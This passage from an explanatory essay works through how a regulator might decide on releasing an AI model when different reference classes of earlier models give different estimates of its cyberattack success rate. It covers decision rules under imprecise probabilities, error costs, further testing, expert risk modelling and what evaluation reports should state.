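| Release | 0.37 | 0.71 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Withhold | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Vetted organisations only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule selects the limited release. A weaker rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Here it keeps all the options, because each is best under one of the classes.

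Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how much the two rules can differ. In his example, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%, and a person chooses among six bets. Γ-maximin chooses a guaranteed 2.35, although for every probability in that range some other bet has a higher expected payoff. The guarantee may still be worth choosing because it protects against a bad guess about the coin. But Troffaes also notes that the rule usually selects a single option even when the person knows nothing, so a definite answer from it doesn't show that the evidence is good.

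The rule can also leave useful evidence unused. The ten failures were about eight times as probable under the curve for A's models as under the curve for reasoning models, but this doesn't affect whether the reasoning models stay in the set. It would take 92 straight failures to bring their estimate below 10%, and long before then the regulator would be using a class whose predictions had been very poor. In the extreme case, which philosophers call belief inertia, someone whose probabilities for a hypothesis cover everything from 0 to 1 learns nothing about it from ordinary evidence.

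One proposed repair is to drop any probability function that made the evidence very unlikely, but the regulator must then choose a cutoff instead of weights. If the cutoff were a fifth of the highest probability that any class assigned to the evidence, the regulator would drop the class of reasoning models, but a cutoff of a tenth would keep it.

Γ-maximin can also go wrong when decisions come in sequence. In a version of an example by Adam Elga, one bet wins 15 if a coin lands tails and loses 10 if it lands heads, while a second bet does the reverse. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, and gives up the guaranteed profit of 5 from taking both. The regulator can avoid this by comparing whole plans, such as "run more attempts and then decide", instead of judging each step alone.

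### The costs of the two errors

The costs in the table were arbitrary, and changing them can settle the disagreement. Write *q* for the chance that the true rate is above the limit, *C*ᵣ for the cost of releasing a model that is above it, and *C*𝓌 for the cost of withholding one that is below it. If those are the only two options, withholding has the lower expected cost when

*q* × *C*ᵣ > (1 − *q*) × *C*𝓌, which means *q* > *C*𝓌 / (*C*ᵣ + *C*𝓌)

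If a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken withholding, the regulator should withhold the model when *q* is above 20%. It should therefore release the model if it uses A's models (9%) or all six models (18%) as the reference class, and withhold it if it uses the reasoning models. If a mistaken release is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and the regulator should also withhold the model if it uses all six models, even though the estimated rate from that class, 5.7%, is well below the limit. If a mistaken release is more than about ten times as bad, the regulator should withhold the model whichever of the three classes it uses.

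So the regulator doesn't need to choose a class if the possible harm is severe enough. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the same intervention may be best under risk models that give very different estimates of damage. But people can disagree about the harms of delay and release as much as about the classes. Developer A has a reason to exaggerate the harm from delay, and a regulator who will get the blame for an attack has a reason to exaggerate the harm from release.

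Minimising expected loss also needs a justification when there is only one decision to make. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) proves that it works over a group of decisions if the predictions are right on average among outcomes with equal stakes. When stakes differ, predictions that are right on average across the whole group can still give the wrong total loss. Suppose a regulator gives each of ten models a 10% chance of causing an accident, and exactly one does, so the predictions were right on average. If an accident would cause a loss of 1 unit for nine of the models and 100 for the tenth, the expected total is 10.9, but the actual total is 100 if the tenth has the accident.

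Höltgen treats the choice of reference class as part of the prediction method and judges that choice by how well the method does over many cases. That standard suits an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but a regulator of frontier models makes few release decisions, and the stakes may rise with each generation.

### Buying more attempts

The quickest way to reduce the disagreement is to run the new model again. Suppose the evaluators want to distinguish a rate of 5%, near the two lower estimates, from one of 21%, near the highest, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

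If they fix the number of attempts in advance, they need 48. If at least six succeed, they conclude that the rate is near 21%, and otherwise that it is near 5%. A model with a true rate of 5% would succeed at least six times in 3% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 21% would succeed fewer than six times in 4% of them. At the $85 per run that AISI reported for its simulated attack, the 48 attempts would cost about $4,100.

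That is cheap compared with what it can save. Suppose there is a one-third chance that the rate is 21% and a two-thirds chance that it is 5%, with the same costs as before. Without more attempts, the best option is the limited release, at half a unit. With them, the expected cost of a wrong decision is

(1/3 × 0.045 × 4) + (2/3 × 0.032 × 1) ≈ 0.08

The attempts therefore save about 0.42 units. If withholding an acceptable model costs developer A a million dollars, the attempts are worth about $420,000, minus the cost of the delay.

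The evaluators can often stop sooner by checking the results as they arrive. If they stop when the results are 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other, 16 straight failures are enough. They already have ten, so six more would be enough. Pilditch's software uses a different rule: by default, it stops only when the interval is five percentage points wide. For one task with a rate near 5%, that would take roughly 360 attempts, far more than this decision requires.

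More attempts help less if the true rate is close to the limit. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the model has a 35% chance of reaching six successes in 48 attempts, so the result would be weak evidence of which side of the limit the rate is on. Distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 12% with the same error rates would take about 600 attempts and cost about $51,000.

### How risk modellers handle disagreement

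Researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk face similar disagreements, though mostly between experts rather than reference classes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into steps and ask experts how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each step. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again.

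A computer simulation then combines the answers. Each run uses the numbers of one expert, chosen at random with equal chances, which keeps that person's view of the attack intact. If one expert gives both steps of an attack a 20% chance and another gives both 80%, the whole attack has an average probability of 34% in the simulation. Averaging each step first would give 25%. Evaluators could treat reference classes the same way, although Murray and colleagues don't discuss this. They describe imprecise probabilities as a clean way to represent beliefs given as ranges, but they note that calculations with them can be demanding and chose another method.

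When nobody knows which expert on a panel is best, it is easy to defend weighting them equally. Equal weights are harder to defend for reference classes because anybody can invent another class, whereas a panel's organisers decide who sits on it.

Discussion can make a panel look more certain than it should. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which simulates expert panels with language models, finds that the spread of first-round answers is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread after discussion. Experts are likely to disagree most where they have the least data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, dangerous capabilities were among the topics with more disagreement, which the paper links to the lack of historical rates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity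 experts must reason about attacks that have never happened.

Murray and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to find which uncertain number contributes most to the upper end of the risk estimate, and suggest researching that number further. They also warn that an unmodelled cause can matter more than anything in the analysis. For example, if tests don't show everything a model can do, every estimate based on them will be too low, and disagreement between the experts won't reveal the error.

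Such risk models are hard to check against real outcomes because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model separately and checking whether its conclusions hold when uncertain inputs change. They also note that most risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a regulator decide which defence to fund first, but it can't show that an AI model's risk is below a limit.

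### What a report should state

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margins regulators ask for, and warn that a numerical score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. An estimate of "10.4%" for the new model would do this. Readers could check the estimate if the report also included the information below.

| What to state | Entry for the invented example |
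|---|---|
| Every class considered | All six models, A's models, models with extended reasoning, and A's models with extended reasoning |
| Why each feature might matter, written before testing | A's models share training methods; extended reasoning may help a model plan a long attack |
| The estimate under each class | 5.7%, 3.9%, 21.5%, and none for the class with one model |
| The result without earlier models | No successes in ten attempts, with an upper bound of 26% |
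| What would reverse the conclusion | The reasoning models' average would have to be below 12%, instead of 25%, to bring their estimate under the limit |
| Weights and costs, and who chose them | Equal weights; 4 units for a mistaken release and 1 for a mistaken withholding |

The report should also give the raw counts and test conditions so that readers can try a class the evaluators didn't consider. The evaluators should write down and date the reasons in the second row before the next 48 attempts.

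Gu and colleagues propose that researchers who borrow old trial data end by stating whether the borrowing was appropriate, whether it added much, and whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. For the new model, borrowing added a great deal, but the conclusion doesn't hold when the reference class changes, and the report should say so.

Finally, the evaluators should state in advance what finding would make them stop relying on earlier models. They could set the threshold at 18 successes in the next 48 attempts. Under each of the three curves, the probability of 18 or more successes is at most 5%, and no earlier model had a success rate that high. The evaluators could also agree to stop relying on earlier models if they learn that developer A trained the new model on records of real break-ins, even if all 48 attempts fail.
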